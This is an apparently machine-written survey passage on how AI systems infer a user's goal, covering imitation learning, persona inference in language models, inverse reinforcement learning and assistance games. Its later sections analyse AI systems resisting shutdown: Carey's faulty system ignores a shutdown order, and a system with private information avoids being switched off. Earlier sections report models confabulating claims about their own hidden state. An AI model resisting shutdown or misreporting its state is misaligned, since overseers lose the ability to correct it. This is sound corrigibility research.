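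Treating its own actions as interventions corrects a system's belief, but doesn't guarantee that it acts well. Ortega and Braun tested their rule on ten-lever bandits against Gittins indices, which calculate the best way to explore. Both did equally well in the end, but their rule did markedly worse at the start. Vuorio and colleagues likewise note that the interventional policy may not identify the hidden variable as fast as possible. In the office, an imitator that follows the rule keeps its belief at 0.7, but still picks at random between a summary and a translation without ever asking.

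How much text counts as one action also matters. A system that treats each word as an action and draws a new goal before each one could switch from summarising to translating mid-sentence. Ortega et al. allow a group of actions to count as one intervention, so a designer could have the system draw a goal once per document and reconsider it when the colleague responds.

### Training with factual and counterfactual signals

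A designer who has written down the whole model can leave out the factor $P(a\mid z)$. A neural network trained on data has no such factor to remove, so Ortega and colleagues change how it learns.

In each round of training, the learner assigns probabilities to the demonstrator's next action, then samples its own action from those probabilities. The learner's action goes into its memory and affects the environment. The demonstrator, who knows the hidden variable, then reveals what they would have done at that point. The learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action, regardless of what the learner did. This is counterfactual teaching, because it uses an action the demonstrator did not actually take. The learner also predicts the results of actions, and its loss for those predictions depends on the actual results, which is factual teaching.

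The procedure works because the learner never saw the hidden variable, and so its past actions carry no information about that variable beyond what earlier results had revealed. A learner that treated them as extra evidence would predict the demonstrator's next action badly and have a larger loss. In a repeated version of the box game, the learner might open box 1 and find a frog, and the demonstrator would then point to box 2. The appendix to *Shaking the foundations* proves that minimising the loss leads to the interventional probabilities if the network is flexible enough to represent them.

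Engineers already used a similar method called DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations a learner gets into. They used it to stop small errors from accumulating, and its advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But when a variable is hidden from the learner, the labels remain necessary however large the network or its dataset.

Counterfactual teaching corrects the learner's belief about a goal, but it doesn't teach the learner to ask what the colleague wants, because the demonstrator who supplies the labels already knows.

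Conversation adds a further difficulty, because the same word is an observation when it comes from the user and an intervention when it comes from the model. A network would have to learn to treat every word in both ways, which greatly increases the number of distinct histories. Three symbols with two possible values each make 8 histories, but 64 if each symbol may be either observed or generated. Ortega and colleagues open their report with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. When the customer corrects it, the assistant agrees that there are tacos, but it returns to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. They also warn that if a model's output enters the data for later training, that training will reinforce the model's delusions. They deduce both points from the theory, and measurements of delusion in trained networks come from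 separate simulations.

### Why recordings alone are not enough

Most demonstrations are recordings, which don't show what the demonstrator would have done if events had gone differently. Suppose an engineer tries to use the office log for counterfactual teaching and picks an entry in which the colleague wanted a translation. The learner predicts the assistant's first action, incurs its loss, and then draws its own action, starting a summary. The log has no record of what would have happened after that action.

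The engineer could switch to another entry that does begin with a summary, but that entry would come from a colleague who wanted one and was therefore satisfied. A learner trained on such substitutes would learn that every summary it starts goes to someone who wants one, which is the delusion the training was supposed to prevent.

A larger log wouldn't help. The log from the box game never contains a frog, because the expert never opens the wrong box. The log from the game with the obliging host looks the same, with a prize in every opened box. A player who picks a box at random should be certain of a prize in the host's game but give it a probability of 1/2 in the box game. Any method that uses only the log must return the same answer for both games, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

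Recordings alone can be enough under further assumptions. Vuorio and colleagues prove this for the case where the hidden variable stays fixed within each recording and the expert takes every action in every situation infinitely often. For each recording, an engineer counts how the environment responded and how the expert behaved. A new imitator then gives most weight to the recordings whose environment best predicts the results it has seen so far, and ignores how well the recordings predict its own actions. The proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length. It also requires an expert who makes every possible mistake, like the one at the slot machine, so it does not apply to the expert who always opens the right box.

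Their practical method relaxes these demands by letting the imitator explore the environment to learn how its responses depend on the hidden variable, without having to consult the expert. This suits a variable like ice, which changes how a car moves. But a goal may affect only how a person reacts, in which case the system could explore only by trying things out on people.

### What causal assumptions recover

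*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a diagram of which variables influence which to work out whether recordings are enough for a system to imitate a demonstrator. In one example, a system learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The drivers responded to the tail lights of the car in front, which the drone can't see from above. In a simplified version with two values for each variable, the drivers always succeed, while a perfect clone succeeds half the time.

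They call the demonstrator's performance "imitable" if the recordings determine a policy that would match it in every world consistent with the diagram. Cloning is valid if the imitator sees everything that directly influenced the demonstrator's action and no hidden factor affects both that action and something else. More generally, matching the demonstrator is possible if and only if some of what the imitator sees accounts for every link between action and success other than the action's own effects. They call this condition the $\pi$-backdoor criterion. The tail light example fails it because the light influences both what the driver does and whether that was the right thing to do.

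A goal usually fails the criterion for the same reason, since it also determines what counts as success. But an example in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) suggests a way round this. A driver reacts to car horns, which a system with only cameras can't hear. The horns depend on the positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side, and it is these positions that affect success. A system that sees all three matches the driver perfectly. Without side cameras, it succeeds half the time whatever it does.

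The equivalent for goals would be a demonstrator who learns about the goal only from a message that the imitator also sees. The message then accounts for the whole link between the goal and the action, so cloning is valid. Removing the senders' names from the assistant's documents would create this situation.

Kumor and colleagues also show that a sequence of actions can be impossible to imitate even though every step passes an older causal test. Their example has two hidden coins. The expert sees the first coin and copies it as the first action. A signal then shows whether the coins match, and the expert's second action follows the signal. The task is to make the two actions differ exactly when the second coin shows heads, and the expert always succeeds. Anyone reading the expert's records can work out the second coin from the first action and the signal, but an imitator that chose its own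 first action without seeing the first coin cannot, and it succeeds half the time. If it reasoned from its own first action as it would from the expert's, its conclusion about the second coin would be unfounded. Their corrected criterion detects such cases by checking each action on the assumption that the imitator will also take all the later ones.

This criterion is impractical for long tasks, so Tagor and colleagues apply it to a short sliding window of recent steps. They assume that influences fade within a limited time and that the causal structure is the same at every step. In one of their simulated mazes, a robot carries a compass that the wind disturbs. Methods that used the compass learned to turn based on its reading and almost never reached the end once the wind changed. The new methods ignored the compass, and across the tasks they averaged 90% of the expert's success rate. Removing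 a misleading input doesn't supply information that only the expert had.

Shao and colleagues separate what the airline's staff knew from costs that nobody knew when setting prices. Their framework works from recordings without a full diagram, but it assumes that the unknown disturbances simply add to the expert's action and that disturbances more than a certain number of steps apart are unrelated. The history up to that many steps ago is then unrelated to the current disturbance, so a statistical method can use it to estimate how the expert responds to events. In simulated ticket pricing, ordinary cloning did little better than random prices, while their method came closest to the expert. Its advantage almost disappeared when the disturbances lasted 20 steps, because history that old provides little information about current demand.

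The framework recovers the expert's average action from histories of the expert's own actions, so it does not by itself prevent delusion when the imitator's actions replace the expert's in those histories. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers generally can't verify how long the disturbances last, and that the method is unsuitable for fields such as healthcare, where the effects of hidden factors are seldom simply additive.

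### When the error hardly matters

Self-delusion requires a hidden variable that influences the demonstrator's actions. If the system can see every such variable, conditioning on its own actions and treating them as interventions give the same answer. According to *Shaking the foundations*, the effect is also negligible if observations reveal enough about the task and the expert's intentions. For example, an assistant that receives the message "please summarise this" already knows the task, so it has nothing to infer about it from its own first sentence.

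Between these extremes, the size of the error depends on how strong the evidence from results is compared with the spurious evidence from actions. In the slot machine example, a failed pull counted three to one against a lever, but the system also counted the pull itself as six to one in the lever's favour. If the best lever paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failure would count nineteen to one against, and the system would soon abandon a bad lever. A more erratic expert also reduces the error, because each action then seems to reveal less.

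Vuorio and colleagues expect the delusion to be large when the expert is consistent and the environment is noisy, and also when the hidden variable always affects the expert's actions but affects the environment only in some situations. Both descriptions fit a skilled assistant working for colleagues who rarely comment on the work.

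## Goal uncertainty in models that predict many different agents

The office log came from one assistant, so a system that learned from it had to infer only what each colleague wanted. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people with different aims and beliefs, usually without reliable labels for who wrote what. To predict the next word well, it has to infer from the text so far what sort of person is writing and what they are trying to do.

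Let $h$ be the text so far, $x$ the next token, and $i$ a possible author together with that author's goal. An ideal predictor computes

$$P(x\mid h)=\sum_i P(i\mid h)\,P(x\mid h,i)$$

This is the average from Gao's argument, with the author as the hidden variable. The first factor, $P(i\mid h)$, is the model's uncertainty about who is writing. The second factor includes any doubt the author has, which can differ completely from the model's uncertainty. Suppose someone asks on a web page whether the library opens on Sundays, and the reply is equally likely to come from a town where it does or a town where it doesn't. Local people know the answer, so the model gives "yes" and "no" about half the probability each and "I'm not sure" almost none. If the page shows that a newly arrived visitor is replying, "I'm not sure" becomes likely, even if the model learned the opening hours from another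 document.

### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this kind of inference with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles to predict what comes next.

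Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both sets. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles, which is about the best possible accuracy. If each token is one proposition, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes both will draw five in a row from the same set one time in 16. Mistaking those authors for A or B authors causes errors in $\tfrac13\times\tfrac1{16}$ of articles, or about 2%.

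Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no beliefs about the propositions, because the articles it generates contradict one another. Larger models behave similarly. Andreas describes an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans with questions that people online often answer wrongly. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful professor raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while prompts full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to under 20%.

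When the network starts an article, the author is not yet determined. If the first proposition it generates comes from A, the probability of an A author rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and that of a B author falls to zero. The network is then using its own output as evidence, as in self-delusion, but this is harmless here because the author is invented, so there is no fact outside the article for the network to get wrong. A real user's goal is such a fact, and the model's own words provide no evidence about it.

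### Sampling one goal from many

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as maintaining a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far. The paper compares this to a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object. A person would choose one object and stick to it, but the chatbot generates answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects that still fit. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

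Later tests with similar games support this account. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 wrote that it had chosen a five-letter word and ruled out the letter A, but when questioned, it wrote that it had no word. A model's description of its own state is weak evidence, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports five games in which ChatGPT had to keep a secret number. It claimed to have a number every time, but when asked to reveal it, ChatGPT made one up in four games and wrote that it had forgotten in the other. The model has no private memory in these games, but as Shanahan and colleagues point out, a chatbot could record its choice in notes that the user can't see.

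*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper. It outputs "Maxwell" as a guess, then generates later sentences as if Maxwell's authorship were established. The same thing happens with a goal. Once a model has generated the opening words of a summary, the most probable continuation is the rest of the summary, however likely a translation was at the start.

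A character's confidence can also fail to match the facts. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Asked for the current champions, it names France, who won in 2018. A knowledgeable person would either know that Argentina had won or admit to being out of date, but the chatbot is playing a knowledgeable person in 2018, who would have had no reason to doubt that answer.

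### The world behind the text

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think it implausible that a large model represents only one author at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor also needs to model those surroundings and how text gets from them into the training data. On this view, the model infers from a prompt which hidden states of the world would have produced that text.

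A model's inference about why someone acted depends on the information it already has. For example, a model that reads a report that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area might infer that he wanted to go home to his family if it has little information about him. If its training data included the fact that he grew up there, it might infer that he left because of an earthquake. A model can therefore infer the wrong goal for a user, even if it reasons correctly, because it lacks a fact that would make another explanation more likely.

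Hubinger and colleagues add that a prompt can only condition the model on observations, not directly on facts. A prompt that describes the writer as a careful expert makes the model predict what follows such a description in real documents, and some people who describe themselves that way are neither careful nor expert. Similarly, "I want a summary" is strong but not conclusive evidence of what a user wants.

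All three accounts mainly concern models trained only to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to finished chatbots. It proposes that a model first learns a distribution over personas, and that later training acts as evidence about which persona the assistant is. For example, training a model to write insecure code when the prompt doesn't ask for it can make the model express a wish to harm people, because malicious people are more likely to write such code. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the model doesn't develop this broader malice, because the request, rather than malice, explains the code.

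There is some evidence that models make inferences of this kind. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a Llama model wrote summaries of news articles while playing different personas. Then, as its ordinary assistant, it judged whether it had written each summary. The more certainty its predictions lost when it read a persona's text as the assistant instead of as that persona, the less often it claimed to have written the text, with a correlation of −0.88 across ten personas. Comparing likelihoods would produce this pattern, but the study didn't identify a mechanism. The inference is unlikely to be exact. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that language models violate a basic requirement of Bayesian updating, which is that a current prediction should equal the average of the predictions expected after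 seeing more data.

Later training can also distort a model's predictions about other people. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and had the model fill in the result. It gave 88% to the side that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Over many such prompts, the same model before its later training typically gave each side about 50%. The assistant's preferences had affected its prediction of the user's coin toss, which should not depend on them. An engineer who reads a chatbot's output probabilities as its beliefs about a user could therefore be misled.

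### Reporting the distribution

Bayesian inverse planning separates the belief about a goal from the choice of what to do. The designer lists the possible goals and supplies a model of how somebody with each goal would act. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(g\mid s_{1:t},a_{1:t})\ \propto\ P(g)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi(a_\tau\mid s_\tau,g)$$

where $g$ is a goal, $s_\tau$ and $a_\tau$ are the person's situation and action at step $\tau$, and $\pi$ is the assumed model of the person. The result is a probability for every goal on the list. If it is 70% for a summary and 30% for a translation, a separate rule can weigh those figures against the cost of a question, as in Simeone's formula. A language model may use similar probabilities internally, but it outputs probabilities for the next token, and the user sees only a sample from them.

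*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a version that infers the person's beliefs along with the goal. This separates the observer's uncertainty about the person from the person's uncertainty about the world. Language models can be components of such systems. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), a language model estimates how likely an instruction would be under each goal. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model also proposes the hypotheses, and a Bayesian calculation combines its estimates into a posterior.

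An explicit posterior over goals shows how the evidence builds up. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) presents a system that helps a person steer towards one of several targets, and infers which one by comparing the person's inputs with the direction of each. On 194 test paths, it identified the right target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three-quarters. A designer could use the posterior to hold back help until one target is probable enough. However, these figures measure accuracy, and a system can be accurate on average even if the probabilities it assigns are wrong.

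### The three-card game

Some developers turn a predictor into an agent by conditioning it on success. They train it on records that begin with a marker for success or failure, then give it the success marker and let it predict the actions. Douglas and colleagues show that this can produce poor play even when the predictor is perfect and nothing about the game is hidden.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

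Suppose all the training data come from players who choose at random. A player who opens with a diamond wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which happens a quarter of the time. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time. Among the winners, the share who opened with a diamond is therefore

$$P(\diamondsuit\mid \text{win})=\frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac14}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac14+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=\frac13$$

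A model conditioned on winning copies this and opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. But if it opens with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winner who started that way did so. Opening with a diamond would therefore always win for this model, but it mostly avoids doing so because the random players in its data usually didn't follow a diamond with two more.

Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The hidden variable is the policy that will choose the later moves. The opening card is evidence about how well players in the data did afterwards, but the model plays its later moves differently from those players. Adding experts to the data helps only if there are enough of them. If a fraction $e$ of players always play three diamonds and the rest play at random, winners open with a diamond more often than with a heart only when $e$ is above one-ninth.

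### Retraining on successful runs

For a policy $\pi$, let $\mathcal G(\pi)$ be the policy that results from conditioning on success:

$$\mathcal G(\pi)(a\mid s)=p_\pi(a\mid s,R=1)$$

where $R=1$ means that the run succeeded. Retraining a model on only its own successful runs has this effect. The incoherence of the policy is

$$\kappa(\pi)=\sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal G(\pi)(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

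The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero if they are the same. A policy therefore has zero incoherence if conditioning on success leaves it unchanged. The table shows the results of applying $\mathcal G$ repeatedly to the random player, with the incoherence summed over the situations in which a win is still possible.

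| Times conditioned on success | Opens with a diamond | Wins | Incoherence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 50% | 37.5% | 2.08 |
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 0.085 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 0.082 |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 0.063 |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 0.041 |
| 5 | 89% | 94% | 0.024 |

The first round makes the opening worse but corrects the later moves. After that, a diamond wins twice as often as a heart, so each later round doubles the odds of opening with a diamond.

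Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy, with incoherence falling to zero. With a single decision, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(a)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a)\,p(R=1\mid a)^k$$

so every action with a lower chance of success eventually disappears. For longer tasks, the proof works backwards. The last decision converges first because it doesn't depend on any later ones. The chances of success at the decision before it then settle down, and the same argument applies there.

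The theorem assumes a finite set of situations and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a single yes-or-no reward at the end. It also assumes that the starting policy has full support, meaning it gives every action some probability in every situation. Without full support, a player might always open with a heart. All of the player's wins would then open with a heart, so retraining would change nothing, and the incoherence would be zero even though the player wins only half the time.

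Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, had already proved convergence for a closely related method. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove without assuming full support that their method converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. They do require some chance of success from every situation. The three-card game doesn't meet this condition, because conditioning on a win is undefined after a diamond and then a heart, but their method allows such dead ends to be removed. All these proofs concern exact probabilities, whereas a real model learns from a limited sample of runs.

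### What happens to doubt about the user

Success in the office depends on what each colleague wants, whereas in the three-card game everyone knows what counts as winning and the model is mistaken only about its own later moves. If developers retrain the cloned imitator on the runs that satisfied the colleague, its share of summaries will rise from 70% to 84% after one round and 93% after two, and eventually it will always summarise. Always summarising satisfies 70% of colleagues, which is the most the model can achieve without asking them what they want.

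The other 30% still want a translation, and the system still can't identify them. Retraining has also removed the only visible sign of this uncertainty, because repeated runs on the same document no longer produce a mix of summaries and translations.

Retraining can't teach this system to ask, because the system gives questions zero probability. Suppose it occasionally asked, and that asking and then doing the right work satisfied 90% of colleagues, while the interruption annoyed the rest. Retraining would then converge on always asking in the first office, and on summarising without asking in the office where 95% of colleagues want a summary. The system's behaviour would suit its uncertainty in both offices, but that uncertainty would be as large as before. Convergence could be slow. If the system in the first office initially asked once in a million requests, questions would take 54 rounds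 to become more common than summaries, even with unlimited data in every round.

Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on its own actions and their real results removes self-delusion. This works only if developers keep the failures, because retraining on successful runs alone would leave the delusion in place.

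## Inferring the goal explicitly, and what can make the inference overconfident

Bayesian inverse planning starts from a list of possible goals. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) replaces the list with reward functions, which can also express trade-offs, such as how much a colleague minds an interruption compared with receiving the wrong document.

### From recorded actions to a posterior

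Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method in 2007. The designer chooses a prior $P(R)$ over reward functions, and then has to specify how somebody with each reward function would behave. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, choosing better actions more often but not always. For a record $D$ of situations and actions, Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the likelihood as

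$$P(D\mid R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q_R^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q_R^*(s,b)}}$$

where $Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At zero, the demonstrator chooses at random. If one of two options is better by 1, a demonstrator with $\beta=1$ picks it 73% of the time, and one with $\beta=5$ picks it 99.3% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

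$$P(R\mid D)\propto P(R)\,P(D\mid R)$$

Programs can rarely calculate the posterior exactly, so they usually approximate it by sampling. They propose a reward function, work out the best behaviour under it, and are more likely to keep the function if it makes the recorded demonstrations more probable.

Only the demonstrator's actions contribute factors to this likelihood, so a designer who keeps the system's own actions out of it avoids self-delusion.

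A posterior over reward functions can also separate doubt about the goal from the demonstrator's indifference between actions. A clone's outputs mix the two together. For example, the system might assign 70% probability to a reward function that rewards only summaries and 30% to one that rewards only translations, while assigning nearly 100% probability to paragraphs and bullet points being rewarded equally.

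The system can't determine which belief to hold from the office log alone, because a 70/30 split is consistent with both kinds. If the designer assumes that all colleagues share one reward function and that the assistant often errs, the split looks like a mild, shared preference for summaries. Repeated requests from the same colleague would help distinguish these explanations. Without them, the system has to rely on the designer's assumptions.

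### Choosing an action from the posterior

A simple rule is to average the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and do what is best under the average. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this is optimal when the system acts alone and learns nothing more about the reward. In the paper's example, a robot makes office supplies for a person who values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. If it knows nothing about $\theta$, its average for $\theta$ is 1/2, so 50 of each is worth 50 and 90 of either item is worth 45. If the person's choices show that $\theta$ is below 1/3, the average falls to 1/6, and 90 staples are worth 75.

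In this setting, the robot's actions depend only on the average value of $\theta$ under its beliefs. A robot certain that $\theta$ was 1/2 would act exactly like one that had no idea what $\theta$ was. Uncertainty changes what such a system does only when it can learn more, or when its designer cares about bad outcomes as well as average ones.

In the office where 70% of colleagues want a summary, the system can learn more by asking. With the full posterior, its expected score is 0.7 for summarising and 0.9 for asking first, so it asks. Some IRL methods keep only the most probable reward function from the same posterior, here the one that values summaries. A system that does this would expect a score of 1 for summarising, so it would never ask.

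Large applications of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually produce a single reward function rather than a distribution over possible ones, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One application they cite is a Google Maps model, which Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The model has 360 million parameters, was trained on 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues' own method approximates a full posterior and can learn from the raw pixels of two Atari games. It uses the posterior to choose cautious policies and to decide where the next demonstration should begin.

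Brown and Niekum use the posterior to estimate how badly a policy could perform. They draw many reward functions from it, calculate how far the policy falls short of the best one under each, and sort the shortfalls. In the office, always summarising falls short by 0 under 70% of the draws and by 1 under the other 30%, so its average shortfall is 0.3 but its 95th percentile is 1. Asking first falls short by 0.1 under every draw. In their example, a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients could request more demonstrations until its bound on the shortfall was low enough. But the bound depends on the assumed $\beta$, and if that value makes the posterior overconfident, a dangerous policy can look safe.

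### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the person a participant. In an assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The human may teach and the robot may learn because doing so increases their shared reward, even without a separate incentive for either.

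This changes what a robot can infer from demonstrations. Suppose that in the office-supplies example the person can make two items before the robot starts, and $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so an expert working alone would make two staples. But a robot that saw this would go on to make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which loses 0.02 but leads the robot to make 50 of each. In the best joint strategy, she does this whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that took her for an expert working alone would still make the right items here, but it would be far too certain about her goal, because it would conclude that $\theta$ was exactly 0.5.

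*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same framework to analyze when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the person, $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If the person always stops harmful actions and allows good ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

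Suppose a wanted summary is worth 1 and an unwanted one −1, and the system assigns a 70% probability to the colleague wanting one. Acting at once is worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$ on average. Proposing the summary and waiting for an answer is worth 0.7, because the colleague blocks unwanted summaries. If the colleague gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth $0.7-e$, so the system should wait only if $e$ is below 0.3. Whenever the system assigns more than a 50% probability to the summary being wanted, this limit equals the probability it assigns to the summary being unwanted. At 95% confidence the limit is 0.05, so the system would act without waiting for a colleague who gives the wrong answer 6% of the time.

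*The Off-Switch Game* illustrates the limit with a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery. The car knows where it should go, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes an agent that is unsure which of two games it is playing. The boundary between asking the human and acting alone is almost a straight line there too, and the less rational the human is, the more uncertain the agent must be for asking to be worthwhile.

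### When the system has finished learning

The main objection to relying on this incentive is that it disappears as the system learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a system uncertain about its goal does better to observe people until it has learned what it can, and then pursue the goal by itself, than to obey them indefinitely. In the off-switch model, too, the advantage of waiting falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty does.

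This would do no harm if the system always learned the right reward function, because it would then override people only when they were mistaken. But it could learn the wrong one and still stop deferring. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour but certain that people want paperclips.

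Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through an example of this kind. A risky course is worth $2-52\theta$ and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the system starts by giving each a probability of 1/2. In 10% of systems, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. A faulty system calculates that the risky course is worth at least 2 whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would change its choice. It ignores an order to shut down, and when $\theta$ is 1, the result is −50. This happens in 5% of cases, which is enough to make the arrangement worse than having no system. A hard-coded shutdown command fixes the problem only if the system can't avoid the state in which the command works.

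The objection therefore shows that designers can't rely on doubt about the reward to protect against errors in their own model. It is weaker against using that doubt to decide whether to ask an ordinary question. An assistant that considers both a summary and a translation possible goals has good reason to ask which one its colleague wants, and that reason should disappear once the colleague answers.

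Deference can fail even without such an error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a system with private information will sometimes avoid shutdown under the best joint strategy, even if the human is perfectly rational. The human might switch it off only because she lacks a fact that the system has. Letting the two communicate a limited amount can even make the system defer less.

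*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a philosophical difficulty with assistance games, which assume that a person has a utility function and let the system be uncertain only about which one. If some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, no single utility function is the true one, and a posterior over utility functions can't represent that possibility.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

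Even with a perfect model of the demonstrator, behaviour seldom determines the reward function. Ng and Russell acknowledged this when they set out the IRL problem in 2000. For instance, any behaviour is optimal under a reward function that gives every action zero reward. Skalse and Abate call this partial identifiability in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), because the data narrow down the reward function without fully determining it.

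Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding a bonus when an assistant opens a document and taking it back when the assistant closes it changes the reward function but not the best way to work. The general form of this change is potential shaping:

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

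Other ambiguities affect what a system does when it takes over the job. Rawat and Rust point out that the formula $\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes each action, always gives a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. A Boltzmann-rational system with this reward would behave just like the demonstrator, so IRL would only reproduce the clone. In the office example, the reward for asking a question would be negative infinity because the assistant never asked one.

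Extra assumptions can exclude such answers. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction in which the researchers fixed the reward for giving up on a story at zero, which let them work out the reward for reading on. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong fixed value can fit the behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people would do in new circumstances. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can also identify the reward function up to a constant.

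Partial identifiability does not necessarily cause overconfidence. If two reward functions explain every possible set of demonstrations equally well, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior, no matter how many demonstrations the system sees. But the data also can't correct a bad prior between the two. If the designer gives one a prior probability of 99% and the other 1%, the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a million demonstrations.

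Even a perfectly rational person can be unable to make a goal clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the first shape requires the next block at the side, while the second allows it at the side or on top. If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of $b$ and the person puts a block at the side, the posterior can't rise above

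$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

even if the robot assumes perfect rationality. With $b=0.3$, this is 46%, so the robot still favours the second shape. If the person wants the first, nothing they can do next will stop the robot from building the wrong one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume the person is trying to communicate. Somebody who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, because only that action distinguishes it from the first. A block at the side therefore suggests the first shape. This assumption makes the robot much more responsive, but the extra confidence is justified only if the person was signalling. They acknowledge earlier criticism that interpreting people's actions this way may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about them, and reply that it gives the person more control in either case.

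### What a wrong model of the demonstrator does

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a designer can't learn the model of the demonstrator from the same data as the reward without further assumptions. According to Skalse and Abate, they showed that a learner looking for the simplest joint explanation will always have degenerate solutions available. For example, an assistant who writes summaries might want to write them and be good at getting what they want, want to avoid writing them and be perfectly bad at avoiding it, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same log, and the last two are no more complicated than the first.

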